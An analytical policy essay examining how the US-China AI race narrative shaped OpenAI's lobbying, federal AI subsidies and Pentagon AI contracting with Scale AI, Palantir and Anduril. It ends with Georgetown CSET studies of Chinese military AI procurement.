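The administration shared this aim and recommended that all federal employees whose work could benefit have access to the most capable language models, and that agencies be able to choose easily among several. It also added a condition OpenAI had not requested, that developers selling to the government keep their models free of "top-down ideological bias". In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic and Google made similar offers. These deals gave the companies a foothold in the civilian government but hardly any revenue, and the bigger contracts were at the Pentagon.

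OpenAI discussed exports in commercial terms. It defined a "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and a smaller market of countries that would prefer to build on American AI. Biden's last export rule had sorted countries into three tiers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but put many more countries in the top one, end the limits on how much computing power each could buy, and keep the strict controls on China. The administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, which ended both the limits and the tiers. It later let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, against OpenAI's recommendation.

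The plan did adopt OpenAI's idea of promoting American AI abroad. Companies can propose packages of American chips, models and applications for other countries, and federal agencies can support the chosen ones with loans, investment and insurance. OpenAI had already started its own programme for foreign governments. Chen notes that OpenAI announced the first project, a large data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates access to leading American chips. OpenAI had described its exports as "democratic AI" that would compete with China's authoritarian AI. The Emirates are a federation of monarchies that bans political parties, so their money, land and energy presumably mattered more to OpenAI than their form of government.

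### How much the submission changed

Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio opened their introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by writing that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race. They also repeated JD Vance's argument, made in Paris in February, a month before OpenAI's submission, that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit established companies. The administration did not need OpenAI to introduce it to the race narrative.

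OpenAI's influence is also hard to separate from that of other organizations. Just Security compared submissions from companies and business groups, including Google and the Business Roundtable, and found that they took similar positions on energy, preemption, exports and copyright. Lehane told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible", but so many companies asked for the same things that officials could have written a similar plan without OpenAI's submission.

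OpenAI did well on energy, purchasing and export promotion, where the administration already agreed with it and could act alone. It did poorly on preemption, which needed Congress, and on copyright, which was largely up to the courts. It used the China argument for all of these requests, so that argument can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

OpenAI had invoked China to ask for public money long before 2025. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Landymore summarises in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Altman apparently made the claim repeatedly, and when officials asked for his source he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*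 that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

Landymore writes that the official who called the claim a sales pitch thought Altman had made it all up, but the words he quotes don't go that far. Altman may have passed on a rumour that happened to suit him. An exaggerated account of the State Council's plan of that year could easily have reached Silicon Valley. Still, telling intelligence officials about a secret Chinese programme based on hearsay was threat inflation, whether or not he believed it. It also doesn't seem to have worked, since OpenAI's first billion dollars of outside investment came from Microsoft, in 2019.

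The same reporting suggests that some people at OpenAI saw rivalry between governments as a way to raise money. In 2017 Greg Brockman, now the company's president, reportedly considered starting a bidding war for its technology among powers such as China and Russia. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a prisoner's dilemma in which every country has to fund OpenAI because not doing so becomes "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. Much of this account comes from a former ethics adviser who had argued against the idea, and people suggest many bad ideas in meetings. But evidence of how a company discussed the race in private is rare.

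### Is China racing to AGI?

OpenAI was more careful in 2025. It mentioned America's approach to AGI and China's determination to lead by 2030 in the same sentence. The 2030 goal comes from the State Council's 2017 plan. OpenAI never claimed that Beijing had an AGI programme, but a hurried reader would still have concluded that both countries were racing to AGI.

Beijing's AI+ Initiative and its March 2026 five-year plan, which barely mention AGI, suggest otherwise. Transformer also cites an article by China's main economic planning agency that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained much more from using those technologies widely than from having them first.

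Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan, a specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese developers are racing, but in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Both views fit Colin Kahl's argument that the US and China are on different paths. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest, calling the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that he fears could come true if enough people act on it. Sheehan and Chan had no part in Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper with Yi-Ling Liu.

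China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that China isn't trying to build it. Trump's plan doesn't mention AGI either. His officials complained in it that slow adoption was holding AI back, and one of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Yet several American companies are trying to build AGI, with a good deal of government support. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build it too.

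The usual comparison of Zhipu's spending with OpenAI's also somewhat understates China's, because Zhipu is far from China's richest AI developer. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, around a twentieth of the $342 billion that Chen gives for the five American companies in 2025. Other Chinese companies also invest, so the gap between the two countries is smaller, but still very large.

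Some Chinese scientists want AGI but expect to reach it by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there and thinks an AI has to interact with the physical world. Official documents that mention AGI are ambiguous because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". An American who looks only for giant chip clusters could miss work like Zhu's, although it also wouldn't look much like a Manhattan Project.

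China's priorities may partly reflect limits on what it can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data from particular sectors. Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, which makes betting heavily on scale unattractive. If these shortages are the main reason for China's priorities, Beijing could change course once it has more chips.

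China could also be hiding its intentions. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to keep quiet about a programme that might bring tighter export controls. But an effort on the scale Altman described would need an enormous number of chips, and China could hardly take them from its leading companies without anyone noticing. There has been no sign of it doing so. There is good evidence against a national crash programme, weaker evidence against a smaller state effort, and almost none against the claim that leading Chinese companies want AGI.

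### From lighter rules to public money

*AI's False Gods* (AI Now Institute, 2025) uses OpenAI as an example of the industry's shift, since about 2023, from resisting regulation to obtaining public money. The institute argues that officials now see the government's proper job as helping the companies rather than regulating them. It calls public money for AI infrastructure a hedge at best and a subsidy for the companies' risky bets at worst. As a precedent, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which it considers a failure. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that program, partly out of fear of Japan.

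OpenAI's submission supports much of this, but the company also asked for fewer rules, and put that request first. Asking for government money was not new either. Altman reportedly did it in 2017, a year before Zuckerberg brought his notes about China to the Senate, and the AI Now Institute had itself listed industrial policy alongside antitrust and privacy in 2023. The bigger change was probably in the government, which had become much more willing to pay.

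Chen thinks "deregulation" is the wrong word for an administration that makes data centres a safer investment, finances exports and buys shares in suppliers. But some of the government help he lists has little to do with China. Companies can again deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income immediately, but this benefits many industries, and Congress had already allowed it in 2010 and 2017. The exemption of computer equipment from tariffs, worth an estimated $19 billion in 2025, helped AI companies more, though it only spared them a tax that the same administration was imposing on others.

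Chen's main complaint is that the public takes on the risk of AI investments without sharing the profits. The complaint is fair for subsidised data centres but not for Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money from the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, so the government gains if the shares rise.

The size of the risk depends on whether AI companies can earn enough. Chen quotes a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10 per cent return, and doubts that they will. Revenue has since grown quickly, with OpenAI and Anthropic together reaching $100 billion a year by July 2026, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. A collapse is less likely than it looked when Chen wrote, but companies growing this fast also need less public help.

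### Whom the support helps

Faster permits and new power lines help the companies that build data centres, which are usually very rich. Loans and guarantees matter more to OpenAI than to Google or Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction out of profits. OpenAI made this point itself, writing that building data centres was especially hard for newcomers competing with "established hyperscalers", the companies with the largest computing networks. Although OpenAI was a newcomer compared with Google, it was an incumbent compared with almost every other AI developer. A federal loan to OpenAI could therefore increase competition among the largest companies while making it harder for smaller ones to catch up.

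The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, is meant to give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. The AI Now Institute says that NAIRR's supporters first presented it as a way to counter concentration in the AI industry, and that Biden recast it in his 2024 national security memorandum as a project for national competitiveness.

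That may have helped NAIRR survive. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but in its 2025 plan it said it would build NAIRR into a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation. The idea also had support in both parties. The House Science Committee (2026) notes that an earlier congressional report on AI had recommended wider access to computing for researchers. In this case the race narrative probably helped universities more than technology companies.

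But the administration also wanted NAIRR to rely on leading technology companies for computing, models and software. This helps university laboratories that have no computing budget. It also teaches students and researchers to work with the products of Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, and gives those companies some influence over what outsiders can study. NAIRR would be a stronger counterweight to them if it owned more of its computers.

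NAIRR is also far too small to create competitors. In 2023 the task force that designed it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, less than 1 per cent of what the five companies invested in 2025 alone. With that money academics could test existing models for flaws and train small ones, but no university could train a rival to the best commercial models. For start-ups, the administration's plan proposed a financial market in which they could buy computing power for short periods instead of signing long contracts with the largest providers.

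OpenAI had suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute", a stronger measure than the partnerships with companies that the administration recommended.

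## Pentagon AI contracts and the firms that sought them

OpenAI charged civilian agencies a dollar for ChatGPT. The armed forces pay far more for AI, and critics have explained how talk of China might help companies sell it to them. The Quincy Institute's 2024 policy brief *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* starts with the investors. Venture capital funds back many young companies in the hope that a few will become enormous. A young American weapons company has one main customer, the Pentagon, so it can grow that large only if the Pentagon buys a lot from it.

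Rebellion Defense, a company backed by Eric Schmidt, raised venture capital before it had a contract, and within two years investors valued it at $1 billion. In 2023 it failed to win Pentagon funding for its main product, a tool for spotting threats on the battlefield, and its chief executive resigned.

The Quincy Institute argues in its brief that competition with China provides the rationale for large Pentagon contracts. It says Silicon Valley kept its distance from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that a contest over technology suits the industry's skills and self-image. It cites Mike Gallagher as someone who both believes in that contest and has a stake in it. Gallagher, a Republican congressman, argued for a rapid military build-up against China, then resigned his seat and joined the software company Palantir.

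The brief also describes earlier "miracle weapons". In Vietnam, the Pentagon built an "electronic battlefield" of sensors and communications to find enemy fighters in the jungle, but the North Vietnamese defeated it with decoys such as fake bridges. In the 1991 Gulf War, the military and its contractors claimed that a laser-guided weapon needed one bomb per target. Congress's auditors later found that destroying each target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

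This history is a good reason to distrust companies' claims about their products, but a weaker reason to expect drones to fail. The Quincy Institute wrote in 2024 that Ukraine depended on missiles, artillery and armoured vehicles rather than AI. Two years later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* treated the need for small, networked, automated weapons as obvious from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The Quincy Institute's criticism of particular American products was better supported. Small drones from American start-ups performed badly in Ukraine, where soldiers found them expensive and unreliable and turned to Chinese ones. That reflects poorly on the start-ups, but it also suggests that China was ahead in cheap drones, which is a fair reason for the Pentagon to worry.

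*How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024) cites an estimate that American military and intelligence agencies awarded about $28 billion to three of the largest technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Microsoft got $13.5 billion, Amazon $10.2 billion and Google's parent company $4.3 billion. These totals aren't limited to AI, and the true figure is probably higher because many contracts are secret. González attributes the spending partly to exaggerated claims about AI and overestimates of China's abilities, which he says executives, investors, think tanks, journalists and Pentagon leaders spread. He also lists the use of AI and drones in Ukraine and Gaza as a cause.

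He puts the combined ceilings of the five largest technology contracts from 2019 to 2022 at $53 billion or more. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract. The amount it has legally committed, called an obligation, is usually much smaller, and payment comes later. Companies often announce ceilings and their critics often quote them, so both tend to make the business look bigger than it is.

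### Scale AI's figures for China

Scale AI prepares data for training AI models and sells the armed forces software for using and testing those models. When Alexandr Wang claimed before Congress in July 2023 that China was outspending the United States threefold, he also called AI "China's Apollo project", TIME reported.

Wang repeated his spending claims in a written statement for the Senate, comparing a 2023 figure of $14.75 billion for China with an American government budget request. The Chinese figure came from *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on a forecast from the market research firm IDC. The forecast covered the whole Chinese AI market, including private companies' spending, so Wang was comparing an entire country's market with one government's budget. China accounted for only about a tenth of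 world spending, which Wang would have had to explain if he had compared the two countries' markets.

He also wrote that China had spent ten times as much as the United States on military AI in 2020 "proportionally", meaning as a share of each country's military budget. If China's military budget was a third of America's, China would have spent only a little over three times as much money.

By January 2025 Wang had dropped the qualification. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that his Washington Post advertisement that month pointed readers to a five-point plan. In the plan, published by Scale AI as a letter, Wang wrote that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on "AI implementation and adoption". He named no source, and the claim can't be checked against his earlier ones because the category was new.

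Wang's 2023 comparison was threat inflation, whether or not he believed it, because his own source didn't support it. That doesn't show that China spent less than the United States on military AI. Secrecy on both sides makes this hard to establish, and the PLA's purchasing records are better evidence than market forecasts.

Wang's recommendations were close to what his company sold. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 30 per cent of their AI investment into data, while the government neglected data and spent roughly 90 per cent on algorithms. He wanted the government to copy the companies, and every federal agency to make its data "AI-ready" by 2027. Other recommendations, such as cheaper energy, would help the industry in general.

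Eight months later Scale signed a five-year agreement with the Pentagon with a ceiling of $100 million. The first order was for $40.7 million of AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $500 million. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) attributes the increase to demand from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. Harris runs Scale's defence business and so has an interest in that explanation, but the Pentagon would have had little reason to raise the ceiling if nobody had been placing orders. Any part of the department can now buy Scale's products through this agreement without inviting competing offers.

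The order of events fits the charge, but Scale was already selling to the Pentagon before Wang testified. In January 2022 it won an agreement worth up to $249 million to test and evaluate military AI. HigherGov, a service that tracks federal contracts, still showed no money committed under it in June 2026. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) described another Scale contract, to test AI tools for the Army, as worth up to $15 million. In March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), Scale won the main contract for Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning.

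Scale also lost one of the biggest contracts in its own speciality, data labelling. In September 2025 the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the military and the intelligence services chose Enabled Intelligence, a smaller company founded in 2020, for work worth up to $708 million. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) calls it the agency's largest data labelling effort so far. Scale lost even though Wang had advertised the AI war in a national newspaper that January and a former Scale executive, Michael Kratsios, was by then the president's science adviser.

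### Palantir and the rules for buying software

Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources so that analysts and commanders can use it. It took early money from the US intelligence agencies' investment fund and has worked for the agencies since 2008, long before AI competition with China became a common argument. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made that argument at length in his October 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation*. He wrote that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency", and blamed the mergers that had reduced the defence industry to a handful of large contractors. He argued that the threat from China required the Pentagon to adopt new technology quickly and with fewer rules. In 2026 he co-wrote a book on how to rebuild American industry and "stop World War III".

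By then Palantir had already won its best-known AI contract. Project Maven began as an effort to use software to analyse drone video of the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google worked on Maven until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir was one of the companies that continued the work. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow events and identify targets. Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, reports that a year later the Pentagon added $795 million without extending the contract beyond May 2029.

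These amounts are also ceilings. By June 2026, two years into the five-year contract, the government had committed $328.9 million of the $1.275 billion, or about a quarter, according to HigherGov. Palantir was the only bidder for the contract.

In the summer of 2025 the Army signed an agreement for Palantir's commercial software that could be worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It is unclear how much the Army has spent. HigherGov listed $13.8 million in commitments in May 2026, while Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions* lists $414.1 million. The two sources may count orders under the agreement differently. The higher figure is about 4 per cent of the $10 billion maximum.

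Sankar's effect on contracting rules is easier to see than his effect on budgets. In 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should be more comfortable with "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the usual rules. NASA invented these agreements in the 1950s to compete with the Soviet Union. A 2016 change in the law let the Pentagon move a company from a successful prototype to production without another competition. Schmidt had recommended the agreements in 2019 as chair of a Pentagon advisory board, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025.

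That year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Scale's $100 million deal in September was one of these agreements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Most of the growth therefore came before Hegseth's directive and Sankar's essay, and officials under several presidents had wanted faster purchasing. Still, the companies asked for a specific rule, often citing China, and got it. There is better evidence that they influenced how the Pentagon buys than how much it spends.

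### Replicator

The Pentagon itself used the China argument in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons within about 18 months. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," she told a meeting of the defence industry's trade association. She expected to pay for it mostly by moving money within the existing budget.

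The Quincy Institute doubted both promises. It pointed out that the F-35 fighter had taken 23 years from conception to approval for full production, though it conceded that Replicator's weapons would be simpler. It also predicted that the services, contractors and members of Congress would protect their existing programmes, so the Pentagon would end up asking for more money.

It was right to doubt Replicator's schedule. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the programme struggled to meet its targets for putting weapons into soldiers' hands. It also reports that The Wall Street Journal exposed a string of test failures in September 2025, and that the Pentagon moved the programme to Special Operations Command later that year. The companies and officials who promised speed had not shown that they could deliver it, though some weapons may well have worked and the programme may still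 have been worth starting.

The Pentagon responded to this disappointment by requesting far more money for the programme, which it renamed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

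The Quincy Institute's prediction about money came true on a scale it can hardly have expected. But the China argument was already available in 2023, when Hicks said she needed no new money, so it can't by itself explain the increase. When Jules Hurst, the official acting as the Pentagon's chief financial officer, presented the request in April 2026, he said that drones were rapidly reshaping the battlefield, a claim based as much on recent wars as on a possible war with China.

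Congress also had to approve the money. Of the $1.5 trillion total request, $350 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority (DefenseScoop (2026)). Breaking Defense (2026) found that most of DAWG's money was in that part and called this a bet. If Congress rejected the reconciliation funding, most of the increase would disappear.

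### What counts as AI spending

DAWG would receive $54.6 billion, about 3.6 per cent of the requested defence budget, up from about 0.02 per cent in fiscal 2026. But its budget is a poor measure of the Pentagon's AI spending. DAWG was previously a small office for testing drones, so its growth exaggerates how quickly military AI as a whole is growing. Hurst described a nearly identical sum, $53.6 billion, as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Contested logistics means moving supplies under attack, and much of the rest would presumably buy airframes, engines and explosives.

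The drone total also leaves out AI and data infrastructure, which the Pentagon lists separately in its budget, according to the defence publisher Janes. Spending on software such as Maven could therefore grow quickly without changing that total. An aircraft with some AI on board might count as AI, as a drone or as an aircraft.

Brookings counted 254 Pentagon AI contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. Their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of contracts roughly doubled while their potential value grew about twentyfold, so a few contracts with very high maximum values must account for much of the increase. The maximum value of Palantir's Army agreement alone is equal to a ninth of the 2026 total. These sums can cover ten years, so it is wrong to express them as a share of one year's budget.

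The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine prominent AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or large stakes in companies that did. The Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion for work by these nine companies in the last fiscal year, or about 0.6 per cent of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. That figure leaves out hundreds of smaller suppliers and includes work that isn't AI. Pentagon AI contracting has grown, but by this measure AI companies were still a small part of the Pentagon's business before the 2027 request.

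### Incumbents and newcomers

If the race narrative mainly protects established companies, they should be getting most of the money, and in military spending as a whole they are. Five contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of what the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts unclassified contracts in fiscal 2025 at $521 billion and reports that the largest companies increased their share of the market. A third of that total is about $170 billion, about thirty times what the nine AI companies had.

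But the five owe this position to ships, aircraft and missiles, and they held it before anyone in Washington talked about an AI race. The newcomers use the race narrative against them. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, says in its mission statement that the old contractors specialise in hardware and can't build the software that future wars will require. Sankar's complaint about mergers is also aimed at the five.

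The $28 billion that González cites for Microsoft, Amazon and Google averages $5.6 billion a year, which would be a large sum for most start-ups but is a small part of those companies' revenue. The Pentagon would have needed computing services even without a race. González sees a danger that it will become dependent on these companies, since a military that rents its software may find it hard to change suppliers. A supplier that is hard to replace benefits from every increase in military AI, whichever company wins the weapons contract.

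Palantir and Anduril are the clearest winners among the venture-backed companies. Palantir's defence revenue grew by an average of 50 per cent a year over the past decade, according to an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, cited in the Bulletin. Anduril won a contract of about $1 billion from Special Operations Command to defend against drones. But Palantir was founded in 2003 and is hard to call a newcomer now. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir took 40 per cent of the unclassified money that the Pentagon committed in fiscal 2025 under a purchasing method meant partly to attract new suppliers. This suggests that a challenger can quickly become an incumbent, although the sum was only $27 million.

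Newcomers can still add competition. The United States had more than 50 major military contractors in the 1980s and has about five now, a shortage Lucas Kunce complained about during the antitrust debate. Palantir had to sue the government in 2016 to win an Army contract, and Enabled Intelligence beat Scale for the data labelling work. The Quincy Institute concedes that start-ups may be more nimble than the old contractors. Competition is weaker once a company is established. Palantir faced no other bidder for Maven, and Scale's customers can place new orders without competitive bidding.

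The investors need this market to grow. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by the Bulletin. The 2025 figure was more than eight times what the nine AI companies received for Pentagon work in a year, although the two groups of companies only partly overlap. Investors can accept low sales for a while if they expect much larger ones, and a $54.6 billion drone budget would help justify their investments. This is the best evidence for the Quincy Institute's claim that the new companies need large contracts.

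The nine companies also increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon by about 60 per cent. The five old contractors still spend far more on political influence, but Lockheed Martin nonetheless faces competition from Anduril, so lobbying money does not decide everything.

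### Contracts that follow military need

Companies can also win contracts because soldiers want their products. Pentagon officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they raised the Maven contract's ceiling because combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, were using Maven more and would soon want more of it. They said commanders were using it to direct operations already under way. Maven is also hard to describe as a product of the China scare because it began in the war against the Islamic State.

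Heavy use of Maven shows that commanders want this kind of software, but not that Palantir's version is the best or the cheapest. Once thousands of people have learned one system and put their data into it, replacing it becomes expensive, so the military tends to keep buying from the same supplier. The officials who reported the demand had also chosen Palantir, so they had some interest in showing that the choice was a success.

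The Pentagon's interest in Silicon Valley also predates most of the lobbying. In the mid-2010s Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, developed a strategy of using AI and automation to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2015 his superior, Ash Carter, went to Stanford University to ask technology companies for help and opened a Pentagon office near Google's headquarters. Many of the companies were reluctant, and China did not publish its AI plan until 2017. The military was already looking for suppliers and had its own argument about China, so Palantir and Scale did not have to persuade it that there was a problem.

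Military need is therefore a good explanation for why the Pentagon buys AI at all, but a weaker one for why it requested 240 times Replicator's budget after that programme missed its targets. A smaller purchase of any systems that had passed their tests would also have met a military need, and Congress would have been better able to judge the next purchase.

### Speed and safety testing

The AI Now Institute also claims that talk of a race weakens the safety testing of military AI. If falling behind China is the greatest danger, time spent on testing seems to give China an advantage. González adds that investors want quick returns and push young companies to go from prototype to production before they have tested enough.

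Hegseth has come close to stating the policy that AI Now fears. In November 2025 he told military leaders and defence executives, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops were less likely to go without what they needed. In 2026 he went further and said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, which means AI systems not always doing what their operators intend.

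The defence secretary may be right about some systems. A program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes can be wrong fairly often and still save money, and a cheap reconnaissance drone that crashes in a test is a small loss. But a small error in software that helps choose targets can kill the wrong people. The harm from a delay also differs greatly between wartime and peacetime. A general rule that speed matters more doesn't account for these differences, and commanders who hear it from the defence secretary are likely to apply it to the dangerous systems as well.

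Hegseth's words don't prove that testing has become worse. The Wall Street Journal's report on Replicator shows that the military was still testing weapons in 2025 and that some failed. DroneXL links the program's move to Special Operations Command to missed fielding targets, so someone was still tracking progress against them. HigherGov shows no money committed under Scale's 2022 agreement for testing military AI, which is less reassuring, although the Pentagon may have done this work through other contracts.

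The evidence about oversight of purchasing is firmer. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many "other transaction" agreements it had or what they were worth. In September 2025 Congress's auditors again found serious gaps in the data. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, warns that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to its promises. The Pentagon hasn't kept the records needed to show whether the faster method produces better weapons.

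The race narrative is only partly responsible for this. Soldiers and officials complained about slow purchasing long before 2017, and Donald Rumsfeld declared war on the Pentagon's bureaucracy on 10 September 2001. Competition with China has made the complaint more urgent and allowed the companies to express it in patriotic terms.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on how the military could use the company's AI models. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI then signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The signatories said the Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The Bulletin's account does not mention either side invoking China, though someone may have done so. The race narrative could support a demand for autonomous weapons,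 if Chinese ones would otherwise react faster, but it offers much less support for surveillance of Americans. That spring Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that the military would not use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

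## What the Chinese military buys and whether the critics ignore it

Alexandr Wang relied on a forecast for the entire Chinese market when he told senators that China was outspending the United States on AI. Better evidence was available from the PLA, which publishes many of its requests and contracts to attract suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have gone through tens of thousands of them, and their three procurement studies are the best support for the charge that critics of the race narrative ignore China's military AI.

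### Contracts from 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) collected 66,207 records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Nearly half were requests, inquiries and corrections. About 21,000 announced equipment contracts, of which 18,354 were public. The researchers searched the public contracts for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm" and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI (a search for "learning", for example, also finds military education), which left 343 contracts.

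Those 343 contracts were 1.9 per cent of the 18,354 public equipment contracts, so AI was a small part of what the Chinese military bought in 2020. State-owned companies and research institutes awarded most of the 18,354, for goods that included toilet seats and ball bearings. AI's share was higher, about one in twenty, among the contracts that the army, navy, air force and other services awarded directly.

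Vehicles, mostly drones, made up 121 of the 343 contracts. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information operations and electronic warfare. The cheapest with a listed price was for a $1,300 alarm system, and the most expensive was for a $3 million platform for managing drone data. The army ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets", and another branch ordered underwater vehicles that steer themselves. Nearly all the vehicle contracts contained the word "intelligent", but the researchers couldn't tell what kind of machine learning was involved, if any.

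Only 205 of the contracts listed a value. These averaged $240,000 and totalled about $49 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues instead used China's defence budget to estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. About 41 per cent of the official $209 billion budget, or $86 billion, goes to equipment. They assumed that AI's share of this money was the same as its share of public contracts, which was 1.9 per cent.

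They called this a minimum because it leaves out most research and the secret programmes. But the calculation could also be too high, because it gives a $240,000 software project the same weight as a much larger order. If AI contracts are smaller than the average contract, AI's share of the money is below 1.9 per cent. The estimate gives a rough idea of scale.

Fedasiuk and colleagues judged Chinese and American military spending on AI to be about equal. For China they gave a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, taking the upper figure from earlier CSET work on military research. For the United States they cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. A third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, so the fairer comparison is with the sum of the two American figures, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion.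 On these numbers, the PLA was spending about as much as the Pentagon or somewhat less, which contradicts Wang's claim of a threefold Chinese lead.

AI was also a small part of both countries' defence budgets. The $1.6 billion estimate is about 0.8 per cent of China's official defence budget. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the think tank CNAS, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He calls the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology.

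### The companies that win the contracts

In a later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They sorted the notices with keywords and an OpenAI model, and a person decided when the two disagreed. Their broad definition included data labelling and any hardware that might contain AI. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, hardly more than the average in 2020.

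That is about $268 million a year, a sixth of the earlier $1.6 billion estimate. Spending didn't necessarily fall, because the researchers were now adding up only published contracts, whereas the earlier team had scaled up from a percentage. Anyone can make the PLA's effort look small or large by choosing which figure to quote.

The number of awards rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues compared only these months because some notices from early 2023 are missing. They reported an increase of 16 per cent, but their counts give an increase of 20 per cent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. Some of this growth could come from the PLA publishing more of its contracts, although it fits what Chinese leaders say they want.

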